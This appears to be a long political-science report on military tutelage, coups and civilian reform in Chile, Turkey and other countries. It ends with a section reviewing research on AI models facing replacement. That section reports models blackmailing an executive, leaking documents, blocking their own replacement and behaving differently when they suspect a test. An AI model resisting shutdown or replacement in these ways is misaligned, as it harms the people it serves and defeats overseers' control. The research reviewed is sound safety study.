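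Pinochet could not be sure of the other services either. *Waiting for Cincinnatus* (Weeks, 2000) describes the navy and air force as silent partners that neither criticised the army nor wanted civilians to gain the power to sack commanders. Their stance helped Pinochet keep his post, but silence during a show of force is weak evidence of what they would have done in a coup. On the night of the 1988 plebiscite, the air force commander had publicly conceded that Pinochet had lost.

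The civilian government also chose not to push Pinochet out. The presidential staff wrote that the government could not both do that and pursue truth and justice over past abuses, so it accepted his presence and pursued its other aims. Without needing new laws, the government treated the guaranteed minimum for the military budget as a maximum, and Aylwin used his veto over promotions against officers accused of abuses. As the economy grew, military spending fell from 2.70% of national income in 1990 to 1.83% in 1994, according to figures that Martínez Sarrasague cites.

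Martínez Sarrasague argues that the army's protections helped bring about its eventual subordination, because they reassured officers and set limits that both sides learned to respect. This is plausible, and it matches the models in which soldiers stay loyal when they expect to keep their position. But officers still resorted to threats twice in three years, and we can't observe how the army would have behaved without the protections.

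### Pinochet's departure and the reforms of 2005

Pinochet retired in March 1998 without a coup, although the date had been known for eight years and, on the closing-window argument, should have been dangerous. He was 82 and was moving to a lifetime seat in the Senate, and the army kept its guarantees after he left. Deadlines may therefore be dangerous mainly when officers lose their protection along with their post.

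The army fought an attempt to impeach Pinochet in 1998, when he moved from army commander to senator for life. Officers telephoned legislators, and rumours spread of veiled threats to the new defence minister. In April the lower house rejected the charge by 62 votes to 55.

British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998, at the request of a Spanish judge. The Chilean forces protested but stayed calm and backed the government's diplomatic efforts to bring him home. The arrest tested their obedience less than it might seem, because the government was also demanding his return and a coup in Santiago could not have freed him.

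Formal reform took much longer. The conservative opposition had rejected it for fifteen years, according to MercoPress' *Lagos hails reforms as the end of the transition* (2005). By the time the parties reached a deal in October 2004, the old rules no longer helped only the right. Frei, who held a Senate seat as a former president, was among those who would lose their seats, according to MercoPress' *"Historic" agreement for reforming Chilean constitution* (2004). NZ Herald reported that when the Senate passed the reforms, a senator who had been Pinochet's minister said the institutions in question had "already served their purpose".

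| Protection in 1990 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Budget floor | Aylwin's government treated it as a ceiling |
| Amnesty | From 1992, courts found that it did not cover kidnapping |
| Commanders whom the president could not dismiss | The 2005 reforms let the president remove them |
| Security Council with half its seats for officers | It became advisory in 2005, and only the president can convene it |
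| Appointed and lifetime senators | They left in March 2006 |
| Share of copper income | Congress repealed the law in 2019 |

President Ricardo Lagos called the reforms "a great day for Chile" (MercoPress 2005). Few scholars had expected them. Weeks wrote in 2000 that Chile was not clearly close to civilian supremacy, though he saw no reason to expect a coup. Gunnels recalls in *Defying predictions?* (2010) that most scholars had been very pessimistic because Chile's new leaders faced the most restrictive rules of any comparable transition.

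### Turkey's reforms under European cover

Turkey's generals could still bring down a government in 1997. In February, at a meeting of the National Security Council, they presented demands to Necmettin Erbakan, the prime minister and leader of an Islamist party. They also rallied secular opinion against him, and he resigned in June. According to Ülgül and Demir, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and other members of Erbakan's party learned from this that they should moderate their programme and challenge the army carefully. Their new party, the AKP, won the election of November 2002.

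The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999. A month after the AKP took office, European leaders promised to open membership talks without delay if Turkey met their conditions, which included civilian control of the military. The government could then present each reform as a requirement for membership. It made the National Security Council's decisions advisory again, as they had been before 1982, added civilians to the council and let a civilian run its secretariat.

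This put the generals in an awkward position, because much of the public wanted to join the Union and the officer corps had long seen itself as the most Western institution in the country. Ülgül and Demir suspect that the government cared more about preventing a coup than about membership. The accession process froze in 2006, but the reforms went on. In 2010 the government ended a protocol that had supported the army's role in internal security. In 2013 parliament rewrote the 1935 law that officers had cited to justify intervening, so that it covered only external threats.

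### A memorandum that failed

In April 2007 the AKP nominated Abdullah Gül, one of its founders, for president. The general staff tried to stop him by posting a statement on its website reminding the government that the state was secular. In 1971 a military memorandum had forced Süleyman Demirel to resign the same day, but Erdoğan's government called an early election and won it with 46% of the vote. Gül then became president, an office that retired officers had once used to watch over civilians.

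The officers did not stage a coup then, even though milder measures had failed, so such failures do not always lead to a coup. A coup against the AKP just after its clear election win would have been hard to justify and perhaps hard to carry out. The officers could also hope that others would act against the party for them. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning it.

The government then benefited from trials that badly weakened the high command. Prosecutors accused a supposed secret network, Ergenekon, of plotting to overthrow the government, and the courts jailed serving and retired officers, including a former chief of the general staff, İlker Başbuğ. The share of the public that distrusted the military rose from 10–12% in 2007 to 27% in 2010. In 2011 the serving chief and the force commanders asked to retire in protest. This let the government fill their posts,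 and it chose as the new chief the head of the gendarmerie, who had few differences with it.

Turkish courts later overturned the convictions, and experts found that key documents in a related case were forged. The trials made a coup by the old high command less likely, but they did so by imprisoning people on unreliable evidence. They also opened senior posts to other officers, some of whom took part in the failed coup of 2016.

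### July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, a faction of the armed forces tried to seize power. The plotters took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage and tried to make him join them, but he refused. Erdoğan called the public into the streets. Esen points out that no government facing an earlier Turkish coup had done this. About 250 people died, not counting plotters. The general staff later estimated that 8,651 soldiers had taken part, around 1.5% of the armed forces' personnel.

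The Turkish government blamed the 2016 coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any involvement. Esen treats the plotters' ties to the Gülen movement as alleged, and notes that they contradict the image of a uniform officer corps devoted to the secular republic. Many of these officers had joined the armed forces in the 1980s, risen to the top under the AKP and helped the government against its opponents before falling out with it. This evidence suggests that the attempt was not the old guardians' delayed revenge for the reforms.

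If that account is right, the plotters had gained from the end of the old tutelage and had a different reason to act. The council that decided senior promotions and retirements was due to meet in early August and could be expected to remove many of them. A network inside the army, rather than the army as a whole, would therefore have been running out of time. Some participants may have had other motives or merely followed orders.

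The government's earlier reforms had given it a friendlier high command but not control over everyone below it. Esen argues that measures against coups by the top commanders should differ from those against coups from outside the chain of command. Turkey had concentrated on preventing coups by the top commanders.

After the attempt, the authorities dismissed around 20,000 officers, soldiers and cadets and arrested another 4,000 officers. About 150 generals and admirals lost their posts or went to prison. Decrees in 2018 put the chief of the general staff under the defence ministry and let the president give orders directly to the force commanders. The police, whose numbers had grown by 36% since 2007, took over guarding parliament.

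Civilian control of the army did not secure democracy in Turkey, where checks on the civilians in power had weakened. The Arab Reform Initiative finds that the new recruitment and training systems stress ideological loyalty and warns that this may politicise the security forces. Ülgül and Demir ask how an army trained under the AKP would treat a government with opposite values. Voters may not get a free chance to elect such a government. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival.

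### What differed from the coup cases

In the earlier worked example, the safe course was to reduce a coup's chance of success before pursuing reform. Neither Chile nor Turkey really followed that order. Chile's army kept its troops, commanders and intelligence service throughout, and Turkey changed its Security Council years before the trials and the largest increases in the police. In both countries, the support that officers could expect for a coup fell first. Chile's conservatives no longer wanted to be the army's party, and Turkish voters had responded to a military memorandum by re-electing the government it targeted.

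Winning an election does not give that protection by itself. Thailand's government had been elected, but in 2014 a large protest movement wanted it gone and the high command acted together. Turkey's commanders were also united in 1980, but not in 2016, when the plotters had to kidnap their own chief and could hardly persuade other units that resistance was pointless.

Outside incentives worked best when they reached officers or the voters whose approval officers wanted. The prospect of European Union membership did this in Turkey for a few years. In Chile, the United States blocked most arms sales while Contreras remained free. All three services were trying to modernise at the time, so the army had something to gain from giving him up.

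Moving slowly probably helped Chile's government, because it could wait for Pinochet to leave and for conservatives to change their minds. But Myanmar's elected government also proposed to reduce the army's seats in stages, and the army overthrew it. Chile's officers could rely on elected conservatives to block reforms in Congress, at least for a while. After 2020, Myanmar's army had no civilian party strong enough to do that.

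## Is tutelage stable? What the cases show together

Turkey, Pakistan, Thailand and Myanmar come closest to fitting the view that tutelage is one phase of a cycle. In each country officers seized power, wrote themselves guarantees, let elections resume and later overthrew an elected government. But the cycle does not have to continue. Most civilian moves against an army's protections brought no coup, and in Chile and Turkey the army eventually lost its guarantees for good.

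The table ranks the six coups by how well a threatened domain explains them, from best to worst. Chile and Turkey after 1997 are at the bottom, and their trigger is the event that set off a show of force or a memorandum.

| Case | Domain at stake | Civilian move | Lesser instruments still available | Closing window | Trigger | Outcome | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso 2015 | The guard's existence | Official advice to break it up | Pressure on the prime minister, already tried | Election in 25 days | The commission's proposal | Coup reversed in a week, guard dissolved | 2025: military rule, after two coups in 2022 |
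| Pakistan 1999 | Choice of army chief | Removal of a second chief in a year | Pressure to resign, but no presidential dismissal | Hours before a new chief took command | Musharraf's dismissal | Musharraf ruled until 2008 | 2026: elected government, army chief very hard to remove |
| Sudan 2021 | Chair of the ruling council, immunity, businesses | Demand for the agreed handover | Blocking votes, a legal case for delay | Handover in November 2021 or July 2022 | Unclear, probably the dispute over the date | Coup, then war from 2023 | 2026: war continues |
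| Myanmar 2021 | Probably the choice of the next commander | Failed amendments, then a second landslide | Veto over amendments, three ministries | Opening of parliament, commander's retirement | Failed talks over voter lists | Coup, then civil war | 2026: former commander is president, veto intact |
| Thailand 2014 | Vetoes shared with courts and Senate | Bill for a fully elected Senate | Court rulings, martial law | Royal succession, date unknown | Cabinet's refusal to resign | Junta until 2019 | 2026: elected government, strong courts and Senate |
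| Turkey 1980 | Possibly internal security or the presidency | None under way | Warning letters, pressure on ministers | None clear | Deadlock after the warning letter | Junta until 1983 | 1990: elected government, strong Security Council |
| Chile after 1990 | Commanders' tenure, immunity | Attempts to remove Pinochet and retire officers | Shows of force, allies in Congress | Pinochet's retirement in 1998 | Cheque case | No coup | 2026: civilian control |
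| Turkey after 1997 | Security Council, presidency | Reforms from 2003, Gül's candidacy | Memorandum, court case against the AKP | None for the high command | Gül's nomination | Memorandum failed; other officers failed in 2016 | 2026: president controls the army, with few checks |

### Which coups a threatened domain explains

An army with many privileges is always in some danger of losing one, so anyone who looks for a threatened domain after a coup will probably find one. A stricter test is whether a well-informed person could have named the domain and the threat to it a week before the coup.

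Burkina Faso passes this test most easily. The guard's future had been in dispute for most of a year, and the guard had reacted each time the issue came up. Diendéré's legal and political troubles may explain why he led the coup, but they explain less well why hundreds of guardsmen followed him.

Pakistan comes next because the corps commanders had said beforehand that they would not let Sharif dismiss their chief. But the reserved domain at stake was Musharraf's own job, so his motive is hard to separate from the army's.

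A published charter set a deadline for Sudan's generals to hand over the chair of the Sovereignty Council, but they may have feared that loss less than prosecution, which threatened them as individuals.

The choice of the next commander is a better candidate for the domain at stake in Myanmar's 2021 coup than the army's veto, which had just held, though the evidence is circumstantial. In January 2021 a well-informed person there would probably have named the veto. Croissant (2021), in *Transforming Civil-Military Relations*, doubts that Min Aung Hlaing's ambition can explain the coup, because the whole armed forces would hardly have run such a risk for one senior general. This is reasonable, but the general and the institution may have been less separate than the argument implies. Geddes and colleagues report that Pinochet's control of promotions let him turn Chile's army into a highly loyal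 instrument within a few years, and Min Aung Hlaing had commanded Myanmar's forces for almost ten.

Thailand and Turkey give the weakest support to the idea that threats to reserved domains lead to coups. Political deadlock and the approaching royal succession explain Thailand's coup at least as well as the threat to shared vetoes does. Violence and deadlock explain Turkey's 1980 coup better than a threat to any reserved domain does.

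Two of the theory's three best cases, Burkina Faso and Sudan, had interim governments. Of the four countries where the armed forces kept reserved domains while elected civilians governed, only Pakistan fits the theory well. The theory may therefore describe unfinished transitions better than settled tutelage.

Control of military appointments was the domain that mattered most across the cases. In Pakistan and probably in Myanmar, the main issue was who would lead the army, and Chile's officers held their second show of force after Aylwin revived a bill on retiring them. Budgets caused less trouble, and Chile's military spending fell as a share of national income without a crisis. Geddes and colleagues list political interference with promotions among the reasons that earlier studies gave for coups, but their list also includes low pay and the nicer uniforms of a presidential guard. Control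 of appointments protects the other privileges, because a government that chooses the generals can choose ones who will accept a smaller budget.

### How often coups happen, and how often they succeed

Large samples help show whether ten quiet years are unusual. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 coup attempts since 1950, citing Powell and Thyne. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, uses the same dataset to count 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. About half of all attempts therefore succeeded. The world has had roughly 12,000 country-years (one country for one year) since 1950, so there has been about one attempt every 25 country-years and one success every 50.

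The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a broader scope. Its current version covers 1945 to early 2026 and has 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. These figures do not independently confirm Powell and Thyne's, because the Cline Center built its list partly from theirs.

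Other lists give very different counts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that the Archigos dataset has only about 145 irregular exits of leaders from 1945 to 2015, just over half of them through coups. Nine more years of coups cannot explain the gap between that number and 245, so the difference must come mainly from what each team counts. Counts differ even for Thailand, which is well studied. Crisis Group called the 2014 coup the Thai army's twelfth, while Political Prisoners in Thailand's *On military coups* (2026) quotes a magazine report that credits the Council on Foreign Relations with a count of 13 successes in 22 attempts since 1932. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that larger updates would soon substantially revise their own data.

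A success rate of one half is also a poor guide to any particular army's odds. Plotters who fail risk prison or death, so officers with poor prospects mostly don't try, and the attempts we observe come from people who thought they would win, though some were badly wrong. A united high command, which can give orders instead of persuading other units, should do much better than the average, and Evren put his own chance at 98%.

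These datasets record coups but not what civilians had done to the army beforehand, which is their main weakness for studying tutelage. Coup counts alone cannot show whether taking privileges away raises the risk of a coup, but a researcher could combine them with a list of budget cuts, dismissals and constitutional reforms.

### Long spells without a coup

Some long spells of tutelage give some support to the view that it is stable. After Turkey's 1983 election, nobody in the armed forces tried to seize power until 2016, and for most of that time the generals still supervised elected governments. Pakistan has had no coup since 1999. Myanmar's arrangement lasted ten years.

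These spells without a coup are less impressive than they look. A country with a constant 5% chance of a successful coup each year, well above the world average, still has a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years and a 36% chance of avoiding one for twenty. Thailand has had 13 successful coups in 94 years, or almost 14% a year. At that rate, it had about a one-in-six chance of avoiding a coup in the twelve years after 2014, which is unusual but not remarkable. It may also have come closer to another coup than the record shows. According to the report quoted by Political Prisoners in Thailand, concern about a new coup peaked in 2025 before it receded.

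Turkey's 33 years without a successful coup are harder to attribute to luck. If the risk were 5% a year, the probability of going that long without one would be about 18%, and at Thailand's rate it would be less than 1%. Something had made successful coups rarer in Turkey, though the generals also brought down a government in 1997 without a coup.

A quiet period may also mean only that nobody tested the limits. Valenzuela draws here on political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's warning that cautious governments could bring about the "slow death" of a democracy without any coup, and gives Guatemala under President Vinicio Cerezo as an example.

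Thailand between 1992 and 2006 shows how such a calm spell can end. Mass protests in May 1992 forced the army out of government, and for the next fourteen years it kept what Croissant, quoting another scholar, calls a "low-key political presence". By the usual measures, Thailand was then one of the more hopeful democracies in the region. The calm depended partly on civilians not contesting control of the army. Parliament did not oversee it, and elected politicians mostly left it alone. After Prime Minister Thaksin tried to break the army's link with the palace and turn the army into a tool of his own rule, the generals overthrew him.

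Tutelage is arguably stable as long as the threat of a coup deters every government from acting against the military. But elections regularly bring in people who see that threat differently, and some of them win by promising to challenge the generals.

Counting challenges is more informative than counting years. In the seven countries in the table, civilians made well over twenty identifiable moves against a military protection, from the retirement of Cemal Tural in 1969 to the repeal of Chile's copper law in 2019. A coup soon followed at most five of these moves. Officers accepted many of the others, including Sharif's removal of Karamat, Myanmar's new post of state counsellor and most of Turkey's reforms after 2003. They resisted the rest by means short of a coup, as Thailand's establishment did in 2023. The tally is rough, since a phased reform could count as one move or several, and many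 of the moves were small. Still, most of these countries are in the table because they had a coup, which should make challenges look more dangerous than they are.

Civilians' choice of timing creates a bias in the opposite direction. They tend to challenge an army when they think they can get away with it, so the moves we observe are probably safer than the ones politicians considered and dropped.

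### Strong enough to threaten, too weak to deter

If tutelage is a stage on the way to a coup, as the second view holds, it should break down as civilians grow stronger. Myanmar's coup did follow landslide victories for civilians, and both recent coups in Thailand followed repeated election victories. But the strongest civilian government in the table was probably Turkey's after the 2007 election, and it suffered no coup. Some of the coups also came when civilians were weak. Sharif removed one army chief without trouble while he was popular, but lost office when he tried to remove another after his popularity had faded. By the time of the 2014 coup, Thailand's government had lost its parliament, its prime minister and much of the capital. Sudan's civilians had split into rival camps by October 2021.

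The danger seems to lie in a middle position, where civilians are strong enough to threaten the army but not to deter it. This resembles the main result of Svolik's model of soldiers and dictators, though his model reaches it in a different way. He explains the reasoning without mathematics in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012).

Dictators usually leave everyday repression to the police. Only the army has the numbers and training to put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people, but whatever a dictator gives the army for this purpose, it can also use against him. The outcome depends on how large a mass threat he faces:

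- Where the threat is small, he can keep the army weak and out of politics. Tunisia's presidents did this for decades, and it worked until the uprising that began in 2010 overwhelmed the police.
- Where the threat is very large, he cannot survive without the army and gives it whatever it asks for. Svolik reserves the word "tutelage" for this situation. In 1936 Cuba's president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress obeyed because the alternative was a certain coup.
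- In between, the two sides bargain by taking risks. The army hints at a coup to get more, and the government defies it now and then to find out whether it means what it says.

Because both sides would rather avoid a coup, the army cannot convincingly name a line that it will always defend, and the government has to guess where the line is. Svolik calls this *brinkmanship*, and a coup happens when one side pushes too far. Coups should therefore be rare at both extremes and most common in the middle, and Svolik found this pattern in his data.

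The model implies that an army's dominance can be very stable when it is nearly complete, but that the arrangement becomes dangerous when the army's power is open to dispute. This report's broader definition of tutelage covers both situations, which may be why scholars studying different countries reach opposite conclusions about its stability.

Elected governments, unlike the dictators in the model, rarely need soldiers to protect them from the public, so the army's privileges are likely to shrink under democracy. Svolik argues that elected leaders can also use their popularity to discourage a coup, which gives them more reason than dictators to test the army. He presents Sharif's two removals of army chiefs as an example of this brinkmanship. The second fits less well than he suggests, because brinkmanship relies on a risk the other side can see, while Sharif prepared the removal in secret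 and tried to complete it before Musharraf could respond.

Croissant applies the same idea to Myanmar. He thinks the timing of parliament's opening, the general's ambition and failed brinkmanship together explain the coup better than any one alone. Neither side knew how far the other would go, even after last-minute talks that China reportedly helped arrange. The army's half-withdrawn threats also look like brinkmanship.

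If he is right, the coup was partly an accident that clearer signals might have prevented. Clearer signals would have been less likely to help if the cause was a commitment problem. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in Myanmar, where the talks failed and the preparations seem to have started weeks before. The Turkish coup was not an accident, since the commanders decided on it in May 1980 and acted in September.

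The model is also difficult to apply to a single country, because nobody can say in advance what counts as an intermediate threat. Turkey in 1980 had very high violence and a prime minister who extended commanders' terms and met some of their demands. In Svolik's terms, this looks close to the extreme where a coup is unnecessary, but the generals staged one anyway. One could answer that the threat was intermediate, but then almost any coup would confirm the theory.

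Some models, including that of Acemoglu and colleagues, treat conflict between rich and poor as one cause of democratic breakdown. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found that conflict between elites and masses over distribution drove less than a third of returns to authoritarian rule. Armies acting for their own reasons could explain many of the others, but the finding does not show that they did, since Haggard and Kaufman suggest a variety of other paths.

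### New guarantees after each coup

Officers' conduct after they seize power is evidence for a cycle. In Turkey, Thailand and Pakistan, a later junta restored or strengthened the guarantees an earlier one had written, and Myanmar's generals have kept every important clause of the 2008 constitution.

Such bargains are common well beyond these countries. Croissant cites his study with David Kuehn of 71 transitions from authoritarian rule to democracy between 1974 and 2010. In 26 of the 29 that began under military rule, the armed forces influenced or dominated the process. Military disaster very rarely forced them out, as it did in Greece in 1974 and Argentina in 1982, and armed rebellion never did. Officers who leave by choice can set terms, and where they did, the usual short-term result was an elected government with little or no control over the army.

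Governing through a party helps officers stay longer. Geddes and colleagues report that dictators who took power by force later created a civilian party or allied with an existing one about 60% of the time. Regimes whose military leaders created a party survived three times as long on average as those without one, though some of this difference may arise because parties are easier to build in stronger regimes. Governing through a party is also an alternative to tutelage for a junta that wants to stop issuing every order itself.

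The cycle can also stall. According to Geddes and colleagues, regimes run by a group of officers usually give way to democracy, while those run by a single strongman rarely do. Myanmar looked like a group regime when it opened up in 2011. Since then Min Aung Hlaing has sidelined rivals and promoted loyalists, so another controlled opening is less likely than the country's history alone would suggest. In Sudan, the forces that carried out the coup went to war with each other, and no elected government has followed.

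Other countries left the cycle in a better way. Besides Chile, Croissant describes Indonesia, where President Suharto's military-backed regime fell in 1998. The army gave up its reserved seats in parliament, its official political role and its control of the police, and serving officers had to leave most civilian posts. It kept its businesses and its nationwide network of local commands. By 2021 Croissant thought a return to direct military rule was unlikely, though he described civilian control as incomplete.

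Croissant attributes part of the contrast between Indonesia and Thailand to how each transition began. Thai officers dictated the terms of their transition, whereas Indonesian officers, divided by Suharto's favouritism, could only negotiate. Turkey after 2007 also fits this explanation, because the generals had lost public trust before they lost the presidency. Croissant also concludes that reform succeeds only with the military's cooperation. That may partly confuse cause and effect, because an army is more likely to cooperate once it doubts that a coup would work.

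The cyclical view therefore describes what tends to happen while a united army can still take power easily. It explains the return of guarantees better than the other views, but not when the next coup will come or why some countries escape the cycle. Svolik's middle range is more useful for the timing. The claim that tutelage is stable holds up best for arrangements that civilians cannot seriously contest or do not want to contest.

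### How much eight histories can show

Most of these histories are well known because they contain a coup. A study of coups alone will find threatened officers in nearly all of them, because armies with reserved domains complain of threats much of the time, including in the many years when they do nothing. Chile, Turkey after 1997 and Indonesia help correct for this bias, but they are also famous successes. The set lacks unnoticed cases, in which a minister quietly trimmed an army's budget.

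The most important missing cases are reforms that civilians abandoned out of fear, which left few traces. We know that Turkey's prime minister considered retiring his commanders in 1980 only because he said so later. Other leaders have presumably dropped similar plans without telling anyone. The Cline Center tries to count coups that never got beyond a conspiracy, but no agreed count of abandoned reforms exists. Without one, nobody can calculate how often a challenge leads to a coup.

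Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of a closing window, a commander's ambition, public disorder and a divided army, especially when several of these occur together. The cases are not independent either, because earlier ones influenced later ones. Thailand's officers in 2014 had drawn lessons from 2006, and Turkey's governing party after 2002 had drawn lessons from 1997.

The evidence is weakest on motives, because much of it comes from coup leaders who had reasons to say that someone else had forced them to act. Evren's list of 103 tasks is better evidence because he wrote it for his own use, but it supports the theory least. Similar private documents from Bangkok or Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital, could easily change the order of the table.

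## How AI models behave when told they will be replaced

Researchers can put an AI model through the same invented crisis many times, change one detail and compare what happens. No one can do this with a real coup, to test whether Turkey's army would have taken power in 1980 without the political deadlock, or Pakistan's in 1999 under a different general. Since 2025, several groups have used this method to study how models behave when they learn that they will lose their position.

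The systems tested are language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In most of the experiments they work as *agents*, which means they can use tools to do things like send email or edit files, as well as write replies.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Much of the debate began with *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues that placed 16 models from across the industry in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent had access to company e-mail and the goal of serving American interests. The e-mails revealed that new leaders had other priorities and planned to wipe the agent. They also contained compromising information about the man responsible for the wipe, which some models used to blackmail him. Anthropic's later post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

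That agent had two possible reasons to resist. It was about to lose its position, and the company had turned against its goal. Lynch and colleagues tried to test these reasons separately. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threat of replacement alone led to harmful actions, and that a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction alone led models to leak confidential documents. Both results are for models from 2025.

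A model that does harm when threatened with replacement, even without a goal conflict, need not have a survival instinct, because it still has a task that being wiped would end. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account behind Anthropic's post, quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal, so it had to prevent it. Theorists had predicted that agents would treat staying in place as a means to their goals. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, where shutdown is final, avoiding it is on average the best policy for most of the objectives an agent could have, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome.

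### Contrived scenarios

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in models available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They criticized the study by Lynch and colleagues because its design left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep its goal, which gave little chance to see whether a model would have lodged a complaint instead.

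This is a good reason not to read 96% as a forecast for real offices, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result. The agent could always have accepted the decision without harming anyone, and models with better training later did so in the same scenario. The experiment therefore measured whether a model would give up its goal when the only alternative was to harm someone.

The scenario was deliberately dramatic. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). More realistic tests are hard to arrange. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and Uuk and colleagues think no responsible researcher could run a study of the most dangerous tendencies that would do well on this measure.

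### Unclear instructions

An agent that is given a task and then learns it will be switched off before finishing has conflicting instructions. If it seems to resist, it may have guessed wrongly which instruction takes priority. The forum post *ai self preservation is probably due to instruction* raises this objection to the blackmail experiments, relying on work in which models accepted shutdown every time in simple scenarios when the prompts contained no conflicting goals.

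Other attempts to clarify the instructions have worked less well. Zhang and colleagues report that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in most of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested, but did not eliminate it. They also report that explicit rules made blackmail rarer in Lynch and colleagues' scenarios but did not prevent it. So ambiguous instructions explain much of the behaviour, at least in some settings, but probably not all of it.

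There is also a dispute about what it would mean if one clear sentence stopped the resistance. One interpretation is that the model never had any attachment to staying on and was only trying to do as it was told. Another is that the model had worked out that staying on would help with its task, but for now gives explicit instructions more weight than that reasoning. The model would behave the same way in the test under either interpretation, but could behave differently in situations that nobody thought to write an instruction for. The second interpretation is more worrying because agents will meet many such situations.

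### Models that suspect a test

In Lynch and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described events as real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it called them a test. (Both figures are far below 96%, so the rate must also have varied a good deal between versions of the scenario.) If suspecting a test makes the model behave better, tests understate the danger. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs to the model, and a run already heading for blackmail may be more likely to include a statement that everything is real.

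When Zhang and colleagues told agents that the episode was an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Of the three models whose saved reasoning they could read, two described almost every episode as a test and still showed self-preserving behaviour.

This does not settle how other models would behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a cybersecurity exercise in 2026 in which newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

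### What training changed

The clearest re-run with a different result comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who studied why Claude models had resorted to blackmail and how to train them not to. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training ended before the blackmail study came out and so could not have included accounts of it.

The researchers attribute this behaviour to a gap in the safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what its initial training had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly. Two findings support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The harmful behaviour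 also became much rarer when the researchers added invented stories about well-behaved AIs to the training, though none of the stories were written to resemble the tests.

Before further training, Sonnet 4 acted harmfully 22% of the time across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime). The table shows how much different kinds of training reduced this rate.

| Further training | Harmful choices |
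|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | 1% |

The bare examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect. A far smaller set of conversations worked about as well as the largest set in the table. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They worked this well only if Claude first rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate stayed at 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains of this kind survived later rounds of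 training.

According to *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had been trained on the broader material. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it lowers the measured rate, which makes problems harder to notice, without making the model much better in general. They do not regard Opus 4.5's score as a guarantee either.

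Training can also make a model more self-protective, even if it has never held a position that it could lose. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on short answers that defend their continued operation by citing unfinished work, working relationships and accumulated knowledge of the user. The models then argued for their own continuation in 36 new scenarios. In one that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued its case clearly but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

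### A broader test of newer models

SURVIVAL (November 2026) tests situations milder and more ordinary than blackmail. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision that affects itself, such as whether to shut down, hand over to a successor, give up access or report its own fault. Zhang and colleagues count any act that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its motive. An AI judge rates the behaviour, and a separate check applies fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions to determine whether the necessary step took place.

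Fifteen models from six developers showed self-preservation in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 episodes. In 70% of those cases, or a little under a fifth of all episodes, the agents blocked the replacement step. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and Claude Haiku 5.5 one of the highest, at 61%, although both are later than the Claude models that stopped resorting to blackmail in an older test. Success on that test evidently did not carry over to every similar one.

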